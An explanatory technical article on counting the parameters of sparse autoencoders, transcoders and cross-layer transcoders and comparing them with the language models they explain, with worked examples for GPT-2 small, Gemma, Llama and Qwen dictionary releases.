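# How large sparse dictionaries and replacement models are compared with the networks they explain

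## The networks, the dictionaries and the sizes to compare

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. One of its main tools is the dictionary, a large set of learned directions. Adding up a few of these directions at a time approximates what the network is computing. Researchers train a dictionary after the network is finished, and they often make it very large. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one for Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta with about 1.24 billion parameters. Their dictionary has 65,536 units for each of the model's 16 layers. The dimensions of its matrices imply 18 to 20 billion parameters, depending on a detail of the design, which is about 15 or 16 times as many as the model has.

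Whether that ratio is alarming depends on what one counts and what one divides by, and both choices require some knowledge of how a language model is built.

### The parts of a transformer

A parameter is a number set during training and fixed afterwards. An activation is a number the network computes afresh for each input. Almost all current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector of activations for each token through a stack of layers. The length of that vector is the activation dimension, d. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because researchers have trained many dictionaries on it. It has 12 layers, d = 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*.

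Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer as two additions, here slightly simplified:

x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre, earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Both parts read from the vector and add their output back to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each token has its own. Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's, while the MLP processes each token separately. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* offers this distinction as an intuition, not a strict rule.

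The MLP in GPT-2 small multiplies its 768 inputs by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each of these through a nonlinear function that pushes negative values towards zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768. The 3,072 units in the middle are the neurons. Modular's *Step 01*, part of a tutorial on building the model, gives this width and notes that it is four times the input size, d. Each neuron has 768 weights coming in and 768 going out, or 1,536 parameters.

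### Counting the network

In each layer, attention has four matrices. Three turn the residual stream into queries, keys and values, the vectors used to match tokens and pass information between them. The fourth turns the result into a vector that the layer adds back to the stream. With the usual settings each matrix is d by d, so attention has 4d² parameters. The MLP has two matrices of d by 4d, which add 8d². The total is 12d² parameters per layer, the formula that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) give in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. It leaves out small terms such as biases (constants that the network adds after a multiplication).

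In GPT-2 small, d² is 589,824, so each layer has 2.36 million parameters in attention and 4.72 million in the MLP, or about 7.08 million in total. The twelve layers together have 84.9 million, which are the block parameters. The embedding table, which is outside the blocks, holds a starting vector for every token in the vocabulary and has 50,257 × 768, or 38.6 million, parameters. Another 0.8 million encode positions, and the small terms add roughly 0.1 million, which brings the network to 124.4 million. This agrees with the 124 million that the Hugging Face user mathemakitten proposed for the model's page in *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*.

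Other figures are also given for the same network. The documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting models, describes GPT-2 small as "an 80M parameter model", presumably the block count rounded down. OpenAI at first published 117 million by mistake. The figures of 85 and 124 million differ because the first excludes the embeddings, a distinction also made outside interpretability. Kaplan and colleagues, who wanted to predict a model's performance from its size, left the embeddings out because the trends were much cleaner without them. The later Chinchilla study used total parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. Embeddings make up almost a third of GPT-2 small's parameters. Their share is usually smaller in larger models, because the blocks grow with the square of d and the embedding table only in proportion to d.

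The 12d² rule also fails for many newer models, including Llama, because they use gated MLPs. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two input weight vectors instead of one, which produce two values from the residual stream. The network applies the nonlinear function to one value, multiplies the result by the other, and writes the product back through a third vector. A gated MLP therefore has 3 × d × (number of neurons) parameters. With 4d neurons, that is 12d², compared with 8d² in the classic design. A gated MLP with about 2.7d neurons has 8d² parameters. In many of these models, several attention heads also share keys and values, so 4d² overestimates the number of attention parameters. For a recent model, the matrix shapes in the configuration file give a more reliable count, and the formula is best used only as a check.

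### Why dictionaries are wider than the activations they describe

Neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes it hard to explain the MLP one neuron at a time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

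Superposition is a proposed explanation for this mixing. A feature, in Nanda's informal sense, is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is Python code". The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the hypothesis holds that networks represent more than n features by letting the directions overlap a little.

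A small case shows how this can work. Take three features and a vector of only two numbers, and give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, the network projects the vector onto that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. A ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes both false readings, and all three values come out right. If the first two features are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. In general, with unit directions w and feature strengths f, the reading of feature i before the ReLU is

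f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) f_j

and the sum on the right is interference. It stays small if the directions are nearly at right angles and if few features are active at once. The second condition, sparsity, is what makes the scheme affordable, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small ReLU networks learn arrangements like this in training, including triangles, and describes the networks as "simulating larger networks". In the set-up, as restated in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a network compresses M features into N dimensions and learns to reconstruct them. As the features become sparser, the network represents more of them in the same dimensions, though this increases interference.

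These were toy models, and *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open how much carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they look, because a network can have them without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network can't distinguish the other three, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the network can't distinguish the features within each pair, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though no directions overlap.

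If superposition holds in language models, a dictionary that separates the features needs more directions than the activations have dimensions, and only a few of those directions should be active on any token. The hypothesis does not specify how many more are needed. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, even whether a layer holds more features than dimensions can be answered only relative to a list of candidate features, a tolerance for error and a class of methods for reading the features out. Researchers therefore choose the dictionary's size themselves. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 units on the same 512 neurons.

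### What the dictionaries take in and put out

The units of a dictionary are its latents, though many papers, including those of Bricken and colleagues, call them features. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the dictionary multiplies by that strength and adds to its output. Training rewards accurate output and penalises activity, so most latents are inactive on most tokens. The average number of latents active on a token is the dictionary's L0.

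A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector and outputs an approximation of it. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might break down the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into latents for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. The SAE describes what the network has computed at that point but does not perform the computation.

A transcoder replaces an MLP's computation. It takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so it is itself an MLP, but it is much wider than the original and most of its hidden units are inactive on any given input. In the simplest arrangement, each layer has its own transcoder.

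In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), as defined in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025), each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. These decoder vectors account for most of the billions in the Llama example. Ameisen and colleagues replace the network's MLPs with the CLT, keep its attention layers and call the result a replacement model. Their CLTs had between 300,000 and 30 million latents in total, with on the order of a hundred active at each token position.

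### What to divide by

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists an SAE that OpenAI trained on the output of the first MLP in GPT-2 small. It has 131,072 latents, each with 768 encoder weights and 768 decoder weights, for a total of about 201 million parameters. That is more than the entire network has, although the dictionary covers only one point in one layer.

| Divisor | Its size in GPT-2 small | The SAE in proportion |
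|---|---|---|
| Activation dimension | 768 | 171 latents per dimension |
| One MLP | 4.72 million parameters | 43 times |
| All blocks | 84.9 million parameters | 2.4 times |
| Whole network | 124.4 million parameters | 1.6 times |

The top row gives the expansion factor, E, the figure that papers on dictionaries most often report. It compares the number of latents with the number of dimensions, so it is the natural measure for studying superposition but a poor guide to parameter count. The widest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues also has 131,072 latents. Its expansion factor is 256, compared with 171 for OpenAI's, yet it has about 134 million encoder and decoder weights, a third fewer, because its vectors have 512 dimensions rather than 768. The factor also depends on where in the network the dictionary sits. If OpenAI had attached an SAE with the same number of latents to the 3,072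 neurons inside the MLP instead of to its output, the expansion factor would have fallen from 171 to 43, while the parameter count would have risen fourfold, to 805 million.

The other three rows are ratios of parameter counts. Dividing by the size of one MLP suits a transcoder best, because a transcoder replaces exactly that part of the network. For an SAE, this ratio only gives a sense of scale, because the MLP still has to run to produce the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Dividing by the size of the blocks is better for a set of dictionaries that covers every layer, and it allows comparison between models with different vocabulary sizes. The size of the whole network is the right divisor for questions about storage, or about whether a full account of a model is larger than the model. In GPT-2 small, dividing by the whole network instead of the blocks lowers any ratio by a factor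 of almost 1.5. When a paper says only "model parameters", the term may refer to either count.

Whichever divisor one picks, the dictionary and the part of the network it is compared with should cover the same layers. The 1.6 in the bottom row understates the SAE's relative size because it compares a dictionary for one layer with a network of twelve. Twelve such SAEs, one for each layer, would have about 2.4 billion parameters, or 19 times as many as the whole network. That ratio is somewhat higher than the 15 or 16 for Llama-3.2-1B and its CLT.

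## Counting sparse autoencoders and single-layer transcoders

A dictionary for one layer consists of two large matrices and a few short vectors, so its size takes one line of arithmetic. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of open dictionaries from Google, define a sparse autoencoder by two equations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

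Here x is an activation vector of d numbers, f holds the strengths of the m latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The encoder matrix W_enc and the decoder matrix W_dec have dm entries each, which makes 2dm weights. The bias vectors b_enc and b_dec add m and d. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In these dictionaries it is a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and replaces it with zero otherwise. Each latent learns its own threshold, which adds another m parameters. The total is

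2dm + 2m + d

The same formula applies to a single-layer transcoder, whose matrices have the same shapes.

The number of biases and thresholds depends on the design. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a TopK function, which keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. This function needs no thresholds, and the paper's encoder has no bias of its own, so the total falls to 2dm + d. The difference is negligible in practice. With d = 768 and 24,576 latents, biases and thresholds together add 0.13% to the weights.

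Miscounting the matrices causes a larger error. McDougall and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, but the two matrices then change independently during training, so together they contribute 2dm parameters rather than dm.

Some transcoders also have a skip connection, a d by d matrix that multiplies the input and adds the result directly to the output:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x

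The skip connection is included because an MLP behaves partly like a linear map. The connection can take over that part and leave the rest to the latents. It adds d² parameters that belong to no latent, so multiplying the number of latents, m, by 2d leaves them out. They amount to 1/(2E) of the 2dm weights, where E is the expansion factor m/d. That is 1% for a dictionary with E near 50 and 16% for one with E near 3.

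### Where a dictionary overtakes the network

Suppose every layer gets one dictionary with the same expansion factor. Since m = Ed, each dictionary has 2Ed² weights. A classic MLP has 8d² parameters and a whole block 12d², and the number of layers cancels, so

dictionaries / MLPs = 2Ed² / 8d² = E/4

dictionaries / blocks = 2Ed² / 12d² = E/6

A transcoder with E = 4 has 4d hidden units, so it has the same shape and parameter count as the MLP it replaces. Above E = 6, the dictionaries have more parameters than the transformer blocks, attention included. Together, they match the parameter count of the whole of GPT-2 small, embeddings included, at E = 8.8. Adding skip connections lowers the first two thresholds to 3.5 and 5.5.

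For GPT-2 small, a dictionary with 24,576 latents (an expansion factor of 32) has 2 × 768 × 24,576, or 37.7 million, weights. One dictionary for each of the 12 layers makes 453 million weights in total, which is 8 times as many as in the MLPs, 5.3 times as many as in the transformer blocks and 3.6 times as many as in the whole network.

Gated MLPs raise the break-even points. With h neurons, a gated MLP has 3dh parameters, so a transcoder matches it at m = 1.5h. If h = 4d, this happens at E = 6 instead of 4. If attention also has its usual 4d² parameters, a block has 16d², which the dictionaries match at E = 8. Applying E/6 to a modern model therefore tends to overstate the ratio.

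The formulas also imply that a dictionary with a fixed number of latents is smaller relative to a larger model. For the classic design, the ratio of dictionary parameters to block parameters is m/(6d), which halves when d doubles. Developers often offer the same few widths for every model in a family, so one needs to know d to work out relative size from a label such as "16k".

### Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3 27B

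Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in December 2025, covers the Gemma 3 family of open language models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The largest model is a good test of the method because the total calculated from its dimensions can be checked against a published one.

A user who reported a loading error on Google's Hugging Face page for Gemma 3 27B posted the model's configuration file. It gives 62 layers, d = 5,376 and 21,504 neurons in each MLP, which is 4d. Attention has 32 query heads and 16 heads for keys and values, each with 128 numbers. The file does not state whether the MLPs are gated, but *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a gating projection in the 1B model of the same family. The count for one layer of the 27B model is then:

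MLP: 3 × 5,376 × 21,504 = 346.8 million

Attention: 5,376 × (4,096 + 2,048 + 2,048 + 4,096) = 66.1 million

Together they make 412.9 million parameters per layer, or 25.60 billion for all 62 layers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 25,600 million parameters outside the embeddings, so the dimensions are right. Without gating, the total would have been 18.4 billion. The embeddings add 1.4 billion, which brings the language model to 27.0 billion. A separate vision encoder has 0.4 billion, but it's best left out because it processes images before they reach the language model and none of the dictionaries cover it.

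The widths also need checking. McDougall and colleagues list transcoders with "16k" and "256k" latents for every layer, meaning 16,384 and 262,144, which are powers of two. Neuronpedia labels the wider size "262k" and has a page for latent 261,216, which could not exist in a dictionary of 256,000.

A 16k transcoder for one layer has 2 × 5,376 × 16,384, or 176 million, weights. A set with one for every layer has 10.9 billion, about 0.4 times as many as the model and half as many as the MLPs it replaces. Skip connections raise the total to 12.7 billion. Transcoders are usually pictured as much wider MLPs, but these have fewer latents than the layer has neurons (16,384 against 21,504), though they are three times as wide as the residual stream. They differ from the original MLPs in their sparsity, since McDougall and colleagues trained them with targets of about 10 or 100 active latents per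 token.

The 262k transcoders have sixteen times as many latents as the 16k transcoders, and therefore about sixteen times as many weights. Each layer's transcoder has 2.8 billion weights. The full set has 174.8 billion, which is 6.5 times as many as the language model, 6.8 times as many as its blocks and 8.1 times as many as its MLPs. At this width, the skip connections add only 1% more weights.

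The transcoders released for Gemma 3 27B are larger or smaller than the model depending on their width, so a claim about their relative size is incomplete without the width. An analysis that used the 16k set relies on an explanation smaller than the network, though this size comparison doesn't measure how accurately the transcoders of each width reproduce the MLPs.

Gemma 3 1B shows the effect of a smaller d. It has 26 layers and d = 1,152, and Google offers the same two widths for it. One 16k transcoder per layer comes to 0.98 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of the model. One 262k transcoder per layer comes to 15.7 billion, nearly 16 times the size of the model, or 22.5 times if the model's embeddings, which make up 30% of its parameters, are excluded.

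### Why a suite's total is not the size of an explanation

Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports "training over 1 trillion total parameters". This total covers dictionaries for five model sizes, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned (chat-adapted) version. Each version has several kinds of dictionary, and most kinds come in more than one width and more than one sparsity. The transcoders come with and without skip connections, and for some settings McDougall and colleagues repeated the training from a different random start. Dividing the total by 27 billion, which gives about 37, therefore doesn't show how large the explanation of the 27-billion-parameter model is relative to the model itself.

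Most of these dictionaries are alternatives to one another. A researcher who wants to replace the MLPs of Gemma 3 27B needs only one width, one sparsity and one version of the model. The 262k transcoders come in two sparsities, with and without skip connections, for two versions of the model. That makes eight sets of 175 billion parameters, or 1.4 trillion in total. Adding everything else that McDougall and colleagues list for every layer of this model brings the total to about 3.5 trillion. So "over 1 trillion" is either a very loose lower bound or a count that leaves out many of the alternatives, and Google DeepMind does not explain which.

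A total should therefore include only the dictionaries that one explanation uses together. Dictionaries on different layers can be added, as can dictionaries for different parts of the same layer, such as a transcoder for the MLP and an SAE for the attention output. Google's attention SAEs read the outputs of all the heads before the final attention matrix, so in Gemma 3 27B their d is 32 × 128 = 4,096, not the width of the residual stream. A set of 262k-wide attention SAEs therefore has 133 billion parameters. Adding the matching transcoders brings the total to 308 billion, or 11.4 times the size of the model, and this sum is legitimate if an analysis relies on both. Dictionaries of different widths for the same part should not be added together, nor should those for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, which are separate networks.

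The folders of a release usually show which dictionaries are alternatives. According to Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card, the "transcoder_all" folder in the repository for the instruction-tuned 4B model holds transcoders for every layer in a small range of widths and sparsities, while the "transcoder" folder holds a wider range for only four layers. A set for comparison with the whole model consists of the transcoders in "transcoder_all" that have one chosen width and sparsity. The release also includes cross-layer transcoders, for the 270M and 1B models only, which need a different formula.

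### The first Gemma Scope and other open dictionaries

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper on this release's predecessor, describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents and "hundreds of billions" of parameters in total. According to a footnote, there are actually over 2,000 SAEs, because each of the 400 comes in several sparsities. The parameter total seems to cover only the 400. Each latent has 4,608 weights in the residual stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 7,168 in those for Gemma 2 9B, so 30 million latents have roughly 140 to 215 billion weights.

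*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the two activation dimensions behind these figures, 2,304 and 3,584, as "neurons per layer". It also lists one more layer for each model than the 26 and 42 that Lieberum and colleagues give. A reader who takes a label like "neurons per layer" literally can get a count wrong by a factor of several. When the text is unclear about what a width refers to, the reader can check the shape of the dictionary's encoder matrix.

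For Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on every layer. One residual-stream SAE per layer adds up to 2.0 billion parameters at the smaller width and 7.9 billion at the larger, or 0.8 and 3 times the model's own count. For Gemma 2 9B, the widths on every layer were 16,384 and 131,072, which give 4.9 and 39.5 billion parameters, or 0.5 and 4.4 times the model's count. They also trained SAEs with up to a million latents, but only on a few layers, and they covered only three layers of Gemma 2 27B. The second release was the first to cover every layer of a 27B model, and its wider set has 6.5 times as many parameters as the model.

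Other groups have published sets of comparable size. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, replaced every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder of 131,072 latents to detect errors in the model's reasoning. With 32 layers and d = 4,096, the transcoders have 34.4 billion parameters in total, 4.3 times as many as the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists two earlier sets for the same model, LXTC-8x and LXTC-32x, named for their expansion factors. LXTC-32x is the same size as Meta's set, and LXTC-8x has 8.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the model.

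Alibaba's Qwen models have several suites of dictionaries. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the transcoders that Hanna and colleagues published for Qwen3 in 2025 all have 163,840 latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses them with models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Because the number of latents is fixed, the smallest model has the highest expansion factor and the largest dictionaries relative to its size.

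*Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents SAEs for every layer of several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Neuronpedia labels the SAE for layer 31 of Qwen3.5-27B "80k". A summary of the release, *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, gives an expansion factor of 16 for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Based on the break-even points for gated MLPs, SAEs of this size at every layer should together have about twice as many parameters as the blocks.

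The suite also covers mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many MLPs for each token. One has the suffix 30B-A3B, meaning 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token. Adding experts does not widen the residual stream, so neither E/4 nor E/6 applies. The SAEs mentioned in the summary have 32K latents at an expansion factor of 16, which implies d of about 2,048 and 134 million parameters per SAE. With one SAE per layer, the set exceeds the 3 billion active parameters at 23 layers, but it would take more than 220 layers to match all 30 billion. Any ratio for these models therefore has to state whether the divisor is active or total parameters. Total parameters are the consistent choice for questions of storage, since an SAE's inactive latents are also counted in full.

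*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, by an individual developer, has almost as many parameters as the model it explains. It includes an SAE with 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers. With d = 5,120, the expansion factor is 8, and the suite has 26.8 billion parameters in total, compared with a nominal 27 billion for the model. The developer trained it only on programming data, so even at this size it is not meant to describe everything the network does.

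| Model | Latents per layer | E | Parameters, one dictionary per layer | In proportion to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 7.1 | 2.0 billion | 0.8 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,536 | 28 | 7.9 billion | 3.0 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 4.6 | 4.9 billion | 0.5 times |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 37 | 39.5 billion | 4.4 times |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 14 | 0.98 billion | 1.0 times |
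| Gemma 3 1B | 262,144 | 228 | 15.7 billion | 15.7 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,384 | 3.0 | 10.9 billion | 0.4 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,144 | 49 | 174.8 billion | 6.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 32 | 34.4 billion | 4.3 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 40,960 | 8 | 26.8 billion | 1.0 times |

The figures leave out biases, thresholds and skip connections. The last column is approximate for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen because the divisor is the model's nominal size. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues published the newest open release, for Qwen3-8B, in November 2026 (*Cross-Layer TopK*). It is a cross-layer transcoder, so it does not belong in this table.

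### Closed models

For commercial models, the number of latents is sometimes public while the size of the network is not. Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also mention one with 34 million latents that Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

Neither number is enough to calculate the size of the dictionary relative to its network. An SAE has 2dm weights, and neither company has disclosed d. Every thousand dimensions would add 32 billion parameters to the GPT-4 dictionary and 68 billion to the one for Claude. The parameter counts of the two networks are also undisclosed. Even the expansion factor, m/d, cannot be calculated without d. OpenAI published code, SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for the GPT-4 latents, but the viewer does not show the matrix shapes that would reveal d.

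Each dictionary also covers only one point in its network. The one for GPT-4 is trained on the residual stream five sixths of the way through. A set of transcoders for Gemma 3 27B has 16.3 million latents in total, about as many as the GPT-4 dictionary, but they are spread over 62 layers, with 262k in each.

The total number of latents can also overstate how much of a dictionary is in use. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They report that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary were alive, while 7% were dead in their own largest SAE, which was trained on GPT-4. Dead latents take up storage, so they belong in a count of the file's size. But they contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so a count of the latents in the working explanation should exclude them. By that count the GPT-4 dictionary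 is larger, with nearly 15 million live latents.

Newer dictionaries are not necessarily wider. The largest cross-layer transcoder from Ameisen et al. (2025) has slightly fewer latents across all its layers than the SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has at a single point in the network. The widest SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million latents.

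## Counting cross-layer transcoders and replacement models

A single-layer transcoder has one decoder. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a decoder for every layer that its latents write to, so its size depends on the depth of the network as well as on its width. Ameisen and colleagues define it by two equations:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ'≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's m latents, and ŷ^ℓ is the prediction of the MLP's output. Every matrix has md entries. The first equation needs one encoder per layer, or L in total. In the second, the prediction for layer 1 takes one decoder, the prediction for layer 2 takes two, and the last layer takes L, which makes L(L+1)/2. GPT-2 small therefore needs 12 encoders and 78 decoders, the same numbers as in the documentation of *decode clt*, a software library for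 training CLTs. The total number of weights is

md × [L + L(L+1)/2] = mdL(L+3)/2

L is the number of MLPs that the CLT covers, which can differ from the number of layers. One of the networks that Ameisen and colleagues studied has 18 layers but no MLP in the first, so L is 17. Thresholds, biases and skip connections add no more parameters per layer than they do in single-layer transcoders, because even in a CLT a skip connection runs only from an MLP's input to that MLP's output.

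A CLT has an average of (L+3)/2 vectors of length d for each of its mL latents, compared with two in a single-layer transcoder. In a 12-layer network, the number ranges from 13 for a latent in the first layer (one encoder and 12 decoders) to two for a latent in the last layer. When only the total number of latents, N, is known, the average can be used to calculate the CLT's number of weights, which is N × d × (L+3)/2 if the latents are spread evenly over the layers.

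### Where a CLT overtakes the network

A set of single-layer transcoders with the same m has 2mdL weights, so the CLT is (L+3)/4 times as large. The number of encoder parameters is the same in both, but the CLT has (L+1)/2 times as many decoder parameters, which Ameisen and colleagues give as about L/2. At 12 layers, the CLT has 6.5 times as many decoder parameters and 3.75 times as many parameters in total.

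The factor matters for fair comparisons. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations compared replications of circuit tracing. To give single-layer transcoders and CLTs for GPT-2 small roughly equal parameter counts, they used 131,072 latents per layer in the transcoders and 32,768 in the CLTs, a ratio of four. By the formula, the transcoders have 2.42 billion parameters and the CLT has 2.26 billion.

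With m = Ed and the classic block of 12d² parameters, the comparison with the network becomes

CLT / blocks = [Ed²L(L+3)/2] / (12d²L) = E(L+3)/24

For single-layer transcoders, the number of layers L cancelled out of the ratio, leaving E/6. For a CLT it does not cancel, because the CLT's parameter count grows with L² and the network's grows only with L. The two counts are equal when the expansion factor E is 24/(L+3).

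| Layers | CLT in proportion to single-layer transcoders of the same width | Break-even E against classic blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.75 times | 1.60 |
| 16 | 4.75 times | 1.26 |
| 26 | 7.25 times | 0.83 |
| 36 | 9.75 times | 0.62 |
| 62 | 16.25 times | 0.37 |

At 21 layers the break-even point is exactly 1, so in a deeper network of the classic design, a CLT with as many latents per layer as the activations have dimensions has more parameters than all the blocks combined. Gated MLPs with 4d neurons raise the break-even point to 32/(L+3), which falls to 1 at 29 layers. Researchers usually train a dictionary to find more directions than there are dimensions, so a CLT for a deep network is normally larger than the blocks.

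For Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and d = 5,376, each additional latent per layer adds 5,376 × 62 × 65/2, or 10.8 million, parameters to a CLT. A CLT with about 2,400 latents per layer, fewer than half the number of dimensions, would have as many parameters as the model's blocks, which have 25.6 billion. At the narrower of Google's two transcoder widths, 16,384, a CLT would have 177 billion parameters, 6.6 times as many as the language model, while the single-layer transcoders of that width together have 0.4 times as many as the language model. At 262,144 latents per layer, a CLT would have 2.8 trillion parameters, 105 times as many as the language model. Nobody has released a CLT for this model.

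Comparing dictionaries of equal width somewhat overstates the practical difference. A feature that persists through many layers can take up a latent in each single-layer transcoder, but a CLT can represent it once. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs needed far fewer total latents to reach a given performance, which offset the extra computing resources each latent required.

### CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama

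Draye and colleagues trained CLTs with an expansion factor of 32 on two networks. The one for GPT-2 small has 24,576 latents per layer:

768 × 24,576 × 12 × 15/2 = 1.70 billion

That is 20 times as many parameters as the blocks have and almost 14 times as many as the whole network. The one for Llama-3.2-1B has 65,536 latents on each of 16 layers:

2,048 × 65,536 × 16 × 19/2 = 20.4 billion

This is about 16 times the size of the model.

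A formula and a parameter count in the appendix of the CLT-Forge paper seem to contradict this count. The formula includes a decoder for each pair of different layers but none from a layer to itself. For Llama, that gives 136 matrices instead of 152, and 18.3 billion parameters instead of 20.4 billion. The omission is probably a mistake, because without same-layer decoders, no latent could contribute to the output of the first MLP, and the latents in the last layer would have no decoders. Harrasse, Draye and three colleagues (2026), who all also worked on CLT-Forge, include the same-layer decoder in their definition in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The appendix also gives 27.4 billion parameters for a Llama CLT, but that figure assumes an expansion factor of 48, while the CLT in the training table has a factor of 32.

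The interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT twice as wide on GPT-2 small. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports an expansion factor of 64, with 49,152 latents per layer and 589,824 in total. The CLT has 3.4 billion parameters, 40 times as many as the transformer blocks and 27 times as many as the whole network.

These ratios count 124 million parameters in GPT-2 small, which assumes that the network uses one table both to embed tokens and to score the next token. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) gives about 163 million for a network of this shape with two separate tables. Dividing by that figure would lower the ratio for Draye and colleagues' CLT from 14 to 10, although the network computes the same thing. This difference in counting may explain lower ratios for GPT-2 in other sources.

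### Widths per layer and widths in total

Developers label single-layer dictionaries by the number of latents in one layer, but a CLT's label often gives the total across all layers. Confusing the two changes the count by a factor of L, the number of layers. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the documentation of the circuit-tracer software, lists open CLTs labelled "426k" and "2.5M" for Gemma 2 2B and "524k" for Llama-3.2-1B. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the same developer's CLTs have 16,384 latents on each of 26 layers for Gemma 2 2B and 32,768 on each of 16 layers for Llama. These multiply to 425,984 and 524,288, so the labels "426k" and "524k" are totals.

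The "426k" CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 426k latents in total and 14.2 billion parameters, 5.5 times as many as the model itself. If 426k were the number of latents per layer, the CLT would have 370 billion parameters. The "2.5M" CLT for the same model has about 84 billion, if its label is also a total. The list also includes a "131k" CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but it is unclear from the label alone whether 131k is the total or the number per layer.

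Gemma Scope 2 also leaves this uncertain. It describes CLTs for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, in widths of "256k" and "512k", without specifying whether those are per layer or totals. The training method suggests that they are totals. McDougall and colleagues initialized each CLT with some of the latents from each layer's single-layer dictionary, which they had already trained. The widest transcoders they trained on every layer have 262,144 latents, so a selection from them could not have filled a CLT with 524,288 latents per layer. This evidence is indirect, since they might have filled the remainder in some other way.

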